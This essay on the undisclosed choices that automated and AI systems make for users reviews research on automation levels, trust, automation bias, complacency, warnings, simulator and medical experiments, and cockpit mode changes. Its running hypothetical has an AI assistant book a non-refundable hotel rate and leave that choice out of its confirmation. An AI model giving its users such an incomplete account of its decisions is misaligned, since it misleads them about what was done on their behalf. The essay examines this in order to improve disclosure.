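# Disclosing the choices AI systems make silently for their users

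## What silent automatic choices are and why people do not check them

People leave many small decisions to software, often without knowing there was anything to decide. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room for two nights in March. The hotel offers a cheaper non-refundable rate and a more expensive one that guests can cancel, and the assistant books the cheaper rate. It sends her a confirmation with the address, dates and price, but does not mention that there was a choice of rates. She would have had a preference, particularly if her trip was still uncertain.

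A silent choice is a decision that the system makes, that the user could have made, that affects the result, and that the system does not show the user at the time. Silent choices can determine which AI model answers a question, which statistical method a program runs, what value a form contains before anyone types, and how a coding tool structures a program. Disclosure here means any message, label, log or question by which a system tells its user that it made a choice and what it chose. Human-factors researchers were studying how people supervise automatic systems long before chatbots existed, mostly in aviation and industrial control. Behavioural economists have separately studied options that someone else selected in advance. Both bodies of work are relevant to how far people check choices they were not told about, and which kinds of disclosure lead them to notice, judge and change those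 choices.

A recommendation differs from a silent choice because the user sees it and can refuse it. If the assistant had proposed the non-refundable rate and asked whether to book it, the traveller might still have accepted carelessly, but that problem needs a different remedy from never having seen the choice. Much of the older research concerns recommendations, so applying its results to silent choices requires some care.

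### A scale of disclosure

Engineers rank automatic systems by how much they leave to the person. The ranking goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Researchers now usually cite the ten-level version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists all the alternatives, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. From level 5 upwards it carries out the action itself, and the levels differ mainly in whether it asks first and what it tells the person afterwards.

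| Level | What the computer does | The hotel booking at that level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The assistant asks before it books the non-refundable rate |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The assistant announces the booking and waits one minute |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The confirmation states that the rate has no refunds |
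| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The traveller can find the terms if she asks or opens the booking details |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The assistant writes a summary that may or may not mention the rate |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The traveller gets no account of the rate at all |

People mostly use this scale to describe how much authority has passed to a machine, but its upper end also works well as a scale of disclosure. From level 7 to level 10, the computer does much the same work, and the levels differ only in what it tells the user. Silent choices fall at levels 8 to 10. Level 9 fits any assistant that writes its own summary of a task, because the assistant selects which of its decisions the user will hear about.

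Level 7 has its own weakness, because the system informs the user only after it has acted. A prompt notice that a room is non-refundable does little to help a traveller if the hotel has already charged her card. The usefulness of a disclosure therefore depends on whether the user can still undo the choice, as well as on the system's level on the scale.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system can be automated to a different level at each stage. The assistant might ask permission before it pays (level 5 for acting) but never mention that it searched only one booking site (level 10 for gathering information). Asking for approval at the end of a task can therefore make a user think she made the decision when the assistant had already made most of it.

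Some engineers have turned the preference for disclosure into a rule. PetroWiki, an online reference work of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, includes among its design principles that automation should never perform or fail silently, and that designers must assume operators will come to rely on reliable automation. Taken literally, the rule against silence would put every decision at level 7 or below. Even a hotel booking involves dozens of small decisions, such as which site to open first and how to sort the results. A user who heard about all of them would stop reading, so somebody has to pick the ones worth mentioning.

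### Trust, bias and defaults

Most accounts of why people fail to check begin with trust. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See also write that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical. Silent choices are a clear case of this, because people cannot observe a decision they do not know about.

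Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is for the task. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it, as with the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. If the assistant has got the traveller's dates right twenty times, she has good reason to rely on it for dates. But if she relies on it equally for cancellation terms, which she has never seen it handle, her trust may be badly calibrated. She lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that varies between the particular functions of a system.

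Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself, to the point of error. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows an automated recommendation despite available information showing that it is wrong. The British Post Office case comes close to this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, while users accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against them. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not point it out. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made this kind of error when the navigation system malfunctioned. Lee and See report that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Silent choices are more likely to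 cause omission errors, because they give the user no advice to follow and no prompt to check.

Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give an example from 2016. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driver assistance and praised it in an email, where he admitted that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. McNeill's emails competed with Autopilot for his attention in this way.

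The terms for pre-selected options come from behavioural economics. A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing, such as travel insurance when a booking site has already ticked the box for it. The default effect is the tendency for people to keep an option more often because it is the default, as would happen if more customers bought the insurance when the box was already ticked than when it was empty. A default can be visible, as the ticked box is, but it becomes a silent choice if the site adds the insurance without showing the box.

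### When checking pays

To call somebody complacent is to presuppose that one knows how much checking the situation warranted. A simple rule gives a first estimate. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the choice is wrong for this user, d the chance that checking reveals the error, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of checking. The left side is the expected saving. A check helps only when the choice is wrong and the check brings that to light, and then it saves L. The rule assumes that the user can still correct the choice at no great cost. If she cannot, the saving shrinks towards zero however likely the error is.

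Suppose the traveller booking the hotel would lose 100 dollars if she had to cancel, there is a 2% chance that the assistant picked the wrong rate for her, and a check would reveal this with probability 0.7. The expected saving from checking is 0.02 × 0.7 × 100 = 1.40 dollars. If she would have to search through the assistant's settings and the hotel's terms, and values that time at 2 dollars, she should not check. If the same information is on a label beside the price, and she values the attention needed to read it at 20 cents, she should read it. If the error rate p falls tenfold to 0.2%, the expected saving drops to 14 cents, and even reading the label is no longer worthwhile. Reading the label breaks even at an error rate of about 0.29%, and searching at about 2.9%.

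People who never open a settings menu may therefore be behaving sensibly. The cost of checking is also often the easiest of the four quantities for a designer to change. The label in the example reversed the decision by cutting that cost from 2 dollars to 20 cents, without making the assistant more accurate.

Checking can become worthwhile when one choice governs many results. If the non-refundable rate is a standing setting that will apply to the traveller's next fifty bookings, and costs her 100 dollars each time if it is wrong for her, L is 5,000 dollars. Even at p = 0.2%, the expected saving from one check of the settings is then 7 dollars. Errors also add up when one maker serves many users. At an error rate of 0.2%, a million travellers who each book one room lose 200,000 dollars between them, although none of them had reason to check. The maker can examine the choice once on behalf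 of everyone, and it is usually the only party that sees the total.

All this assumes that the user has some idea of the numbers, which she also lacks when the choice is silent. Someone who doesn't know there were two rates cannot estimate the chance that the assistant used the wrong one, or what the mistake would cost. At best she relies on her general impression of the assistant, formed from things she could see, like dates and addresses. Silence also tends to lower d, because she is less likely to find an error if she doesn't know what to look for. So even a perfectly rational user will check silent choices too little when the hidden stakes are high, and may waste effort when they are low.

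### What a disclosure has to get through

Information that is easy to provide must still reach the user. Michael Wogalter, a psychologist who studies product warnings, models a warning as a message that must pass through a series of stages in the recipient, from attention through comprehension and beliefs to motivation and behaviour. The message can be blocked at any stage. For silent choices, four steps matter most: the user must notice the disclosure, understand it, judge it relevant to her own case, and act on it.

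The losses multiply. Imagine 100 travellers for whom the non-refundable rate is the wrong one, all of whom receive a confirmation with a label about refunds. Say that 60% notice the label, 80% of those understand it, 50% of those who understand it think that it matters for their trip, and 90% of those change the booking. These figures are again only illustrative. The share that ends up with the right rate is

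0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.216

or about 22%. Most of the single steps look respectable, yet nearly four travellers in five keep the wrong rate. Larger type might bring noticing up to 100%, and the total would still reach only 36%. Getting every reader who understands the label to see that it concerns her would double the total to 43%. A designer who works on the wrong step can spend a good deal of effort for little.

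A traveller who is certain of her plans loses nothing by ignoring the label, so her inaction does not show that the label failed. If an experiment reports only how many people changed a choice, without establishing who had reason to, readers cannot tell whether the disclosure failed.

Real disclosures often fail at the first step, which is being noticed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles over drivers' misuse of its Autosteer function, and sent out a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks on the driver, along with a text summary. Owners could read the summary or not, Kahn and colleagues write, and videos of users indicate that the instructions were easy to ignore. People who receive many warnings, most of them of little use, also become less likely to notice later messages, an effect called alert fatigue.

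The relevance step is probably harder for disclosures than for the warnings Wogalter had in mind. A warning on a bottle of drain cleaner names the danger, but a user who reads "Rate: non-refundable" has to work out for herself that it could hurt her. Trust interferes at this step too, because a user who thinks well of the assistant has a reason to assume it chose sensibly. The last step, acting, takes effort, so a user who would have to cancel and start again may understand the label, agree that it matters, and still leave the booking as it is.

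### Whether failing to check is a fault

The checking rule suggests that inattention is often a reasonable way to save effort, and some work on monitoring points in a similar direction. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way for operators to divide their attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and measures how inefficiently they actually divide it. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model rated monitoring as less efficient among people with constant, highly reliable automation. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion that complacency explained their poor performance. In this model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in the formula above a smaller p always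 weakens the case for a check. The two need not agree, because the formula describes a single check that takes a known amount of time or effort and the model describes a continuous division of attention. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to infer complacency from a low rate of checking alone.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system's cue, or its silence, without consulting contradictory evidence within her reach. One explanation in the literature is that people save mental effort where they can, so they rely on the cue instead of searching for evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this as negligence, and in high-stakes work as a moral failing, because the person should have known better given her role and exposed others to avoidable harm. The charge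 fits a doctor or a pilot but hardly applies to the traveller, who has no professional duty to read hotel terms and risks only her own 100 dollars.

In strong automation bias, a person has seen the contrary evidence but follows the system anyway because they trust it too much. Jovchevski and colleagues call the result epistemic deference, which means treating another agent's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent. Their main example is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists made their own estimates before seeing an AI system's. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the pathologists replaced a correct figure with a wrong one.

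One objection is that these pathologists may have been right to defer, because it is rational for someone who is unsure of her own estimate and has seen the system do well to give its answer more weight, even if it turns out wrong this time. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on whether reliance matches what the system can do, not on the user's confidence in herself. They add the case of a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy but sees that an AI score marks the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the data behind the score underrepresent people with irregular gig income, like this applicant, but follows the score because it has generally been accurate. If he is wrong, they argue, his decision was biased, however little confidence he had in his own view.

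The loan officer is a convincing example because he knew about the flaw in the data. The bad outcome adds nothing, since a sound policy of deferring will also produce some bad outcomes. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite in support a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who had judged their partner very likely to refuse cooperation, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The result shows that people override their own judgement for an AI, but whether they were wrong to do so depends on what they had reason to believe about the AI.

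Jovchevski and colleagues make two further objections to strong automation bias, which concern a person's autonomy and her ability to justify decisions more than her accuracy. A radiologist who believes that a nodule needs follow-up but discharges the patient because the software classed it as benign acts against her own belief, and on many accounts of autonomy her action is then not fully her own. They concede that this argument fails if she was undecided, but they still see a loss of autonomy if repeated errors by the system would not reduce her trust in it. The second objection is that institutions keep a human in the process so that someone can answer for the decision with reasons about the case at hand, and "the system is usually right" is not such a reason. Jovchevski and colleagues allow that deference may be rational where a system reliably outperforms people on tasks that people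 cannot verify in reasonable time.

Sometimes people defer for reasons that have little to do with trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the professional risk of their decisions. In terms of the checking rule, part of L had moved from the judge to the defendant.

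For silent choices, the most important part of their argument is a condition on what counts as evidence within reach. The person must have been able to recognise the contradiction with the expertise her role calls for. Information does not qualify if design or workload makes it unreasonably hard to obtain. They apply this to Lavender, software the Israeli military used to produce lists of targets in Gaza. They argue that, to the extent that analysts had no time to verify a name, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias.

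By that standard, a traveller whose refund terms were four screens away was neither biased nor negligent, and any fault belongs to whoever designed the confirmation. If a label beside the price shows the terms, she can easily check them and is partly responsible if she misses them. Disclosure can therefore protect users and also shift blame onto them, which gives a company some reason to disclose in forms that satisfy a lawyer but that few customers will read.

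## Experiments on checking automated advice in flight simulators and medicine

Putting the refund terms beside the price makes them easy to check, but people also overlook accurate information already on their screens. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often this happens in an experiment published in 1999. They gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that sometimes failed, and half had only the instruments.

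### An aid that sometimes failed

Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight flights of about eight minutes each, according to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research. The aid announced events on the screen and recommended what to do. The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

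The aid failed to announce an event six times. A student who did nothing made an omission error, while pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing. Another six times, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a student who followed it made a commission error. Students without the aid had no directives but faced the same six unannounced events, so their misses show how often people overlook such events when they have no aid to rely on.

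| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Does not apply |
| Correct responses when the aid worked, out of 88 | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students who had the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and losing about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If all mistakes are equally serious, the aid is worth having. It does more harm than good if a mistake made when the aid fails is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary mistake. That could easily happen in a real cockpit, where missing an engine fire is far more serious than missing a radio call.

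Overtrust, at least as people report it, does not explain these results, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its directives were right, but the students put both figures at about 82%. They still followed two in three of its false directives, and only one student in the aided group followed none. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Perhaps they no longer saw those tasks as theirs, however accurate they thought the aid was.

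Professional pilots also acted on false automated advice, though one might expect them to do better than students working for course credit, who had little to lose. Aviation Today, a trade publication, describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, but they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not be enough evidence to do so. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of highly automated aircraft were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. People's reports of their own checking are therefore weak evidence that they checked.

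### Why steady performance lowers detection

People have more trouble catching an automated system's failures when its performance never varies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

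The likely reason is that a person with three tasks decides how often to check each one partly from what earlier checks showed. If the automation performs steadily, each check confirms the last, and nothing prompts a person who mostly ignores the automation to watch it more. If its performance alternates, a run of failures every other ten minutes shows that a good spell can end. If this explanation is right, constant performance does harm even when reliability is low, and the constant condition did include a routine with a low detection rate. The explanation also fits the result for participants who only monitored the automation, since they had no other task to look at.

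*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice with a consistently reliable system may even increase complacency, because it gives people more evidence that the system can be trusted. A traveller whose AI assistant has handled her bookings well for months is in a similar position to the people with the constant routine. The assistant's maker can't reasonably make it less reliable every ten minutes to keep her alert, so researchers have mostly tried to change users or the way they work.

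### Training, partners and accountability

Skitka tested three remedies together in a second experiment with 144 students on the same flight task. Some worked alone and others with a co-pilot, who helped monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. The experimenters told one third of the students that they could verify the aid's directives and another third that they must. They told the rest that people over-rely on such aids, explained both kinds of error and described how to prevent them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" attached to every directive.

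Only the training about the bias reduced the number of false directives students followed. Students who received it followed 2.59 of the six on average, against 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after the instruction that they must verify. That is about a third fewer than after ordinary training, but still more than four in ten. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

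The "Verify" prompt failed because it appeared on correct and false directives alike, so the students couldn't use it to tell which ones to check. The second person's failure to help is more surprising, because two people should have twice the chance of noticing a gauge. Skitka had raised the possibility of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when working in a group. The multiplication problems may also have mattered, since they gave the co-pilot a competing task. A partner with nothing else to do might have caught more, but few workplaces can afford one.

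Holding people accountable has a similarly weak record. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable of their own accord did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But that may be because careful pilots both feel accountable and check, in which case telling a careless pilot that he is responsible will achieve little. In a hiring experiment, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) had people use an AI-based dashboard to choose among job applicants, and found that reminding them they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more.

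Telling participants about possible system errors did make them check more. Those who checked more also tended to select more suitable applicants, although this was again a correlation. Kupfer and colleagues and Skitka agree that telling people how a system goes wrong can help. In both studies, though, people improved at handling advice shown on the screen, and Skitka's training did not help with events that the aid failed to mention.

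Experiencing an automated aid's failure can affect people more than being warned of one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and proposed a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the rest. In the test that followed, it missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

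Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked the first fault that the automation missed, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. For the second such fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the warned students seem to have needed one real failure, beyond the warning, to learn to catch them. The groups were tiny (18% is two people out of eleven), but the first difference is large enough to take seriously.

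Having seen missed faults made no difference when the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of students across the two groups carried out the wrong repair. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the reverse pattern. Students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system any more often when the aid reported nothing wrong.

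People can evidently adjust their trust in one function of a system at a time, which Lee and See would call functional specificity. This is a sensible way to learn, but it works badly for silent choices. A traveller who catches her assistant entering a wrong date will probably check dates from then on, but she has no new reason to check refund terms. She may discover a problem with those only when she tries to cancel.

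Some errors occur even after a thorough check. Students who followed the false diagnosis had checked about half of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who caught it had checked 89%. But one in five of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of such errors, and that training and procedural changes do not address all of them. People may look at a reading without taking it in, or take it in and still give the aid's diagnosis more weight, and telling them to look more often does not help with either problem.

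### Radiologists, doctors and newer AI

The aids in these simulators followed fixed scripts, while newer AI systems give advice on much harder questions. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Health care was the most common field, with 11 studies. The experiments usually measured automation bias as agreement with wrong AI recommendations, which corresponds to a commission error.

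Wrong advice affects even very experienced doctors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of highly experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. In a study by Bond and colleagues, 30 physicians read heart traces, and incorrect automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians.

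Less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a risk category that was too high, but omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience. In Matzen and colleagues' study of visual search with automated detection, users had more trouble noticing a target the system had missed than a false alarm. Skitka's students, by contrast, made more commission errors than omission errors. The tasks may account for the difference, because a gauge in its red zone is conspicuous once somebody looks at it, whereas a radiologist who doubts an unmarked scan has to search the entire image. Finding a choice that an AI system didn't mention is probably more like checking the scan.

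Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and other physicians diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human. The radiologists relied on the advice labelled as AI even though they rated it as lower in quality. Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 people on identifying aircraft and found that those with minimal knowledge of AI tended to avoid its advice, while those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much. People with the most knowledge came closest to relying on it appropriately.

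Three of the 35 studies found that people followed recommendations that fitted what they already believed, which challenges the idea that people defer to AI in general. One of them, by Selten and colleagues, tested 124 police officers with advice that either matched or contradicted their own view of an incident. Romeo and Conti reply that this cannot explain cases like Gaube's radiologists, who followed advice they claimed to think little of. That is a fair point, but someone can rate a source poorly and still agree with a particular recommendation. The same person could easily both defer to AI and favour advice that confirms their beliefs. The three studies matter for hidden choices because they suggest that users will investigate results that surprise them and leave alone those that look as expected, such as a confirmation with the right hotel and dates, whatever its refund terms.

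The review is better evidence that the problem occurs than of how common it is, because Romeo and Conti searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which favours studies that set out to look for these problems. They also use "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably, although the two may need different remedies.

### Why explanations often do not help

Romeo and Conti found that explanations, which are meant to help users spot bad reasons for an AI system's advice, often do not improve users' decisions and can increase reliance on wrong advice. They can also make a system more acceptable to users. In an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps that highlighted the areas on which the AI based its suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they tended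 to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

Changing the length or format of explanations has not solved the problem. In a study of personnel selection with 1,403 participants, Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations increased mental load and made the information harder to process. But when Jacobs and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, those with little information worsened the effect of wrong recommendations the most. Naiseh and colleagues compared four formats among 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and none significantly improved their ability to detect bad advice.

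These results make sense if users treat an explanation as a sign of competence. An AI system can explain a wrong answer as readily as a right one, so the presence of an explanation is not evidence that the answer is right. To benefit, the user has to test the explanation against something else, such as the scan or the patient's history. Under the checking rule, an explanation is useful if it makes a check easier or more likely to reveal an error. A heatmap that draws the eye away from the missed tumour makes a check less likely to reveal the error.

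Vasconcelos and colleagues had a more favourable result with 731 people solving mazes, finding that explanations could reduce over-reliance under some conditions. They argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against its benefits. Easy explanations helped most when the task was hard. Mazes suit this well because checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is much easier than finding the route. Few medical explanations are so easy to check. The same is probably true of advice from language models, which often comes as fluent paragraphs with reasons included. The reasons help a doctor who can quickly compare them with the patient's record, but otherwise they may mostly make the advice more persuasive.

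When a user does not know about a choice, a short statement of it can be more useful than an explanation. If the assistant writes "This rate has no refunds", the traveller learns what it chose and can compare that with her plans. A paragraph on why the assistant prefers low prices might reassure her without prompting that comparison.

### Making people decide first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they see or accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in 2021 with 199 participants, who chose ingredient substitutions in a nutrition task. One design showed the AI's suggestion only if the participant asked for it. Another had participants decide before seeing the suggestion, then let them revise their decision. The third made them wait for the suggestion. Other participants received the suggestion with a simple explanation or a statement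 of uncertainty, and one group had no AI help.

According to Romeo and Conti, the forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong, compared with the simple explanations. They do not say how large the reduction was. When the AI was right, the two approaches did about equally well, so the extra thinking does not seem to have made people reject good advice.

Users nevertheless trusted the forcing functions less and preferred the simpler designs, because the forcing functions demanded more mental effort. They gave lower ratings to the designs that helped them perform better. If a company tests its designs by asking customers which they like, the version that protects them best may therefore score worst. People who enjoy demanding mental work also gained more from forcing functions than others did, though they may well have needed them least.

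Later studies have concentrated on the second design, in which the person decides first. Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge a defendant's guilt, and those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues compared the effects of seeing the AI's advice before and after deciding, among 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the advice first improved diagnostic accuracy overall but also increased the influence of wrong advice. Doctors who decided first either stuck too firmly to their initial judgement or, when the AI agreed with them, later trusted it too much.

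Time also affects how well such a design works. Cao and colleagues varied how long 40 participants could study a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion and how long they had to decide afterwards. More time beforehand encouraged participants to trust their own judgement, and less time afterwards increased the suggestion's influence. A forcing function may therefore be less effective in a busy clinic than in a laboratory, particularly if staff can enter any first answer to make the advice appear.

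People who are asked to decide first also need to know what there is to decide. For the hotel booking, the assistant would have to ask the traveller, before picking a room, whether she wanted a refundable one. The question would itself disclose the choice, and that disclosure might help her more than any reflection the question prompted.

The experiments give little guidance on how people would do without such a question, because their participants always had something to react to, usually the advice itself. When the aid in Skitka's experiment failed to announce an event, the gauge or the map still showed it. The students overlooked 41% of those events, even though they knew that the aid could miss things and that their instruments were accurate. A pilot who misses an automatic mode change also has a display that shows the new mode, and a clinician can at least see a pre-filled value in the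 form. The traveller has time to read her confirmation and isn't operating a joystick, so the 41% cannot simply be applied to her. But however carefully she reads the confirmation, she won't learn from it that there were two rates if it doesn't mention them.

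## Automatic mode changes in airline cockpits

An airliner's autopilot often changes mode without an instruction from the crew, and a label on the pilots' main display changes each time. This is disclosure at level 7 of the scale, where the system acts and then always informs the person. Pilots miss many of these changes, even though they have years of training and their own lives are at stake.

### What a mode is and how it changes

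A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and what target it works towards. In altitude hold, the autopilot keeps the aircraft at a fixed height. In heading select, it steers towards a compass heading a pilot has dialled in. The autothrottle, which moves the engines' thrust levers, has its own modes. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to a 2004 paper by the Boeing researchers Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw, quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008).

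Pilots select modes with buttons and knobs, but the automation also changes modes by itself. When a climbing aircraft reaches its assigned altitude, the autopilot switches from climbing to holding that altitude, as the crew expects. Other changes are side effects of something a pilot did for a different reason. On the Boeing 747-400, entering a new cruising altitude in flight can put the automation into a mode called VNAV ALT. The aircraft then does not start descending at the planned point unless a pilot takes an extra step.

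A mode can also change by accident. Rosenkrans recounts several reports that captains sent to NASA's incident-reporting system in 2007. In one, a Boeing 737 flew through the wake of another aircraft, and its roll mode switched from heading select to control wheel steering. Neither pilot realised that the aircraft was turning past its assigned heading until air traffic control intervened, by which time it was about 70 degrees off course. In another, a first officer cleaning the control panel with a wet wipe knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb.

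The flight mode annunciator is a strip of text at the top of the primary flight display, the screen that shows speed, height and attitude. On a Boeing 777 it has one column each for the autothrottle, roll and pitch, and a field for the autopilot's status. Each column contains a short label such as SPD or HDG HOLD. When a label changes, a green box appears around it for ten seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends that designers include such a cue, and gives ten seconds as an example of a suitable duration.

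*Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) describes how a 777 pilot must work out from the display labels whether the automation is controlling the airspeed. If the autothrottle label is SPD, the autothrottle is controlling the speed. If it is HOLD or THR, the autothrottle is engaged but is not controlling the speed. The autopilot may still be controlling it by raising and lowering the nose, so the pilot has to read the pitch label, remember which pitch modes work that way, and confirm that the autopilot is on.

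In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA, Sarter (2024) defines mode awareness as pilots' knowledge and understanding of the automation's present and future status and behaviour. Without it, pilots may find the aircraft doing something they did not expect, which researchers call an automation surprise. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed in France after its crew unintentionally commanded an abnormally steep descent because they believed the autopilot was in a different vertical mode.

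### How often pilots look at the annunciator

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published the best-known measurements in 2007. They tested ten captains and ten first officers, all experienced 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, on a one-hour simulated flight. The flight, which Mumaw (2000) describes in *What's it doing now?*, went from San Francisco to Los Angeles with real checklists and a controller on the radio. The experimenters changed the pilots' clearances along the way to create difficulties with the automation, and an eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked.

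The pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the primary flight display and 25% at the navigation display. They looked at the annunciator 2.5% of the time, in glances that averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic changes.

In an experiment that Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker published in 2006, twelve professional pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Amsterdam to London. The automation changed mode 418 times over twelve flights. Pilots caused 247 of these changes and the automation caused 171. According to Sarter's review, the pilots looked at the annunciator within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes and after 10 to 20 seconds for another 13%. They never looked at it for the remaining 40%. Whether a pilot or the automation had caused the change made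 no significant difference.

The flying pilot checked 56% of the changes, and the monitoring pilot checked 65%. These average about 60%, so the 40% seems to describe what a single pilot missed, and a crew of two would have missed less. If the pilots' lapses were independent, both would have missed about 15% of the changes. The lapses probably aren't independent, since both pilots tend to be busy at the same moments, but the crew can't have missed more than the 35% that the monitoring pilot missed.

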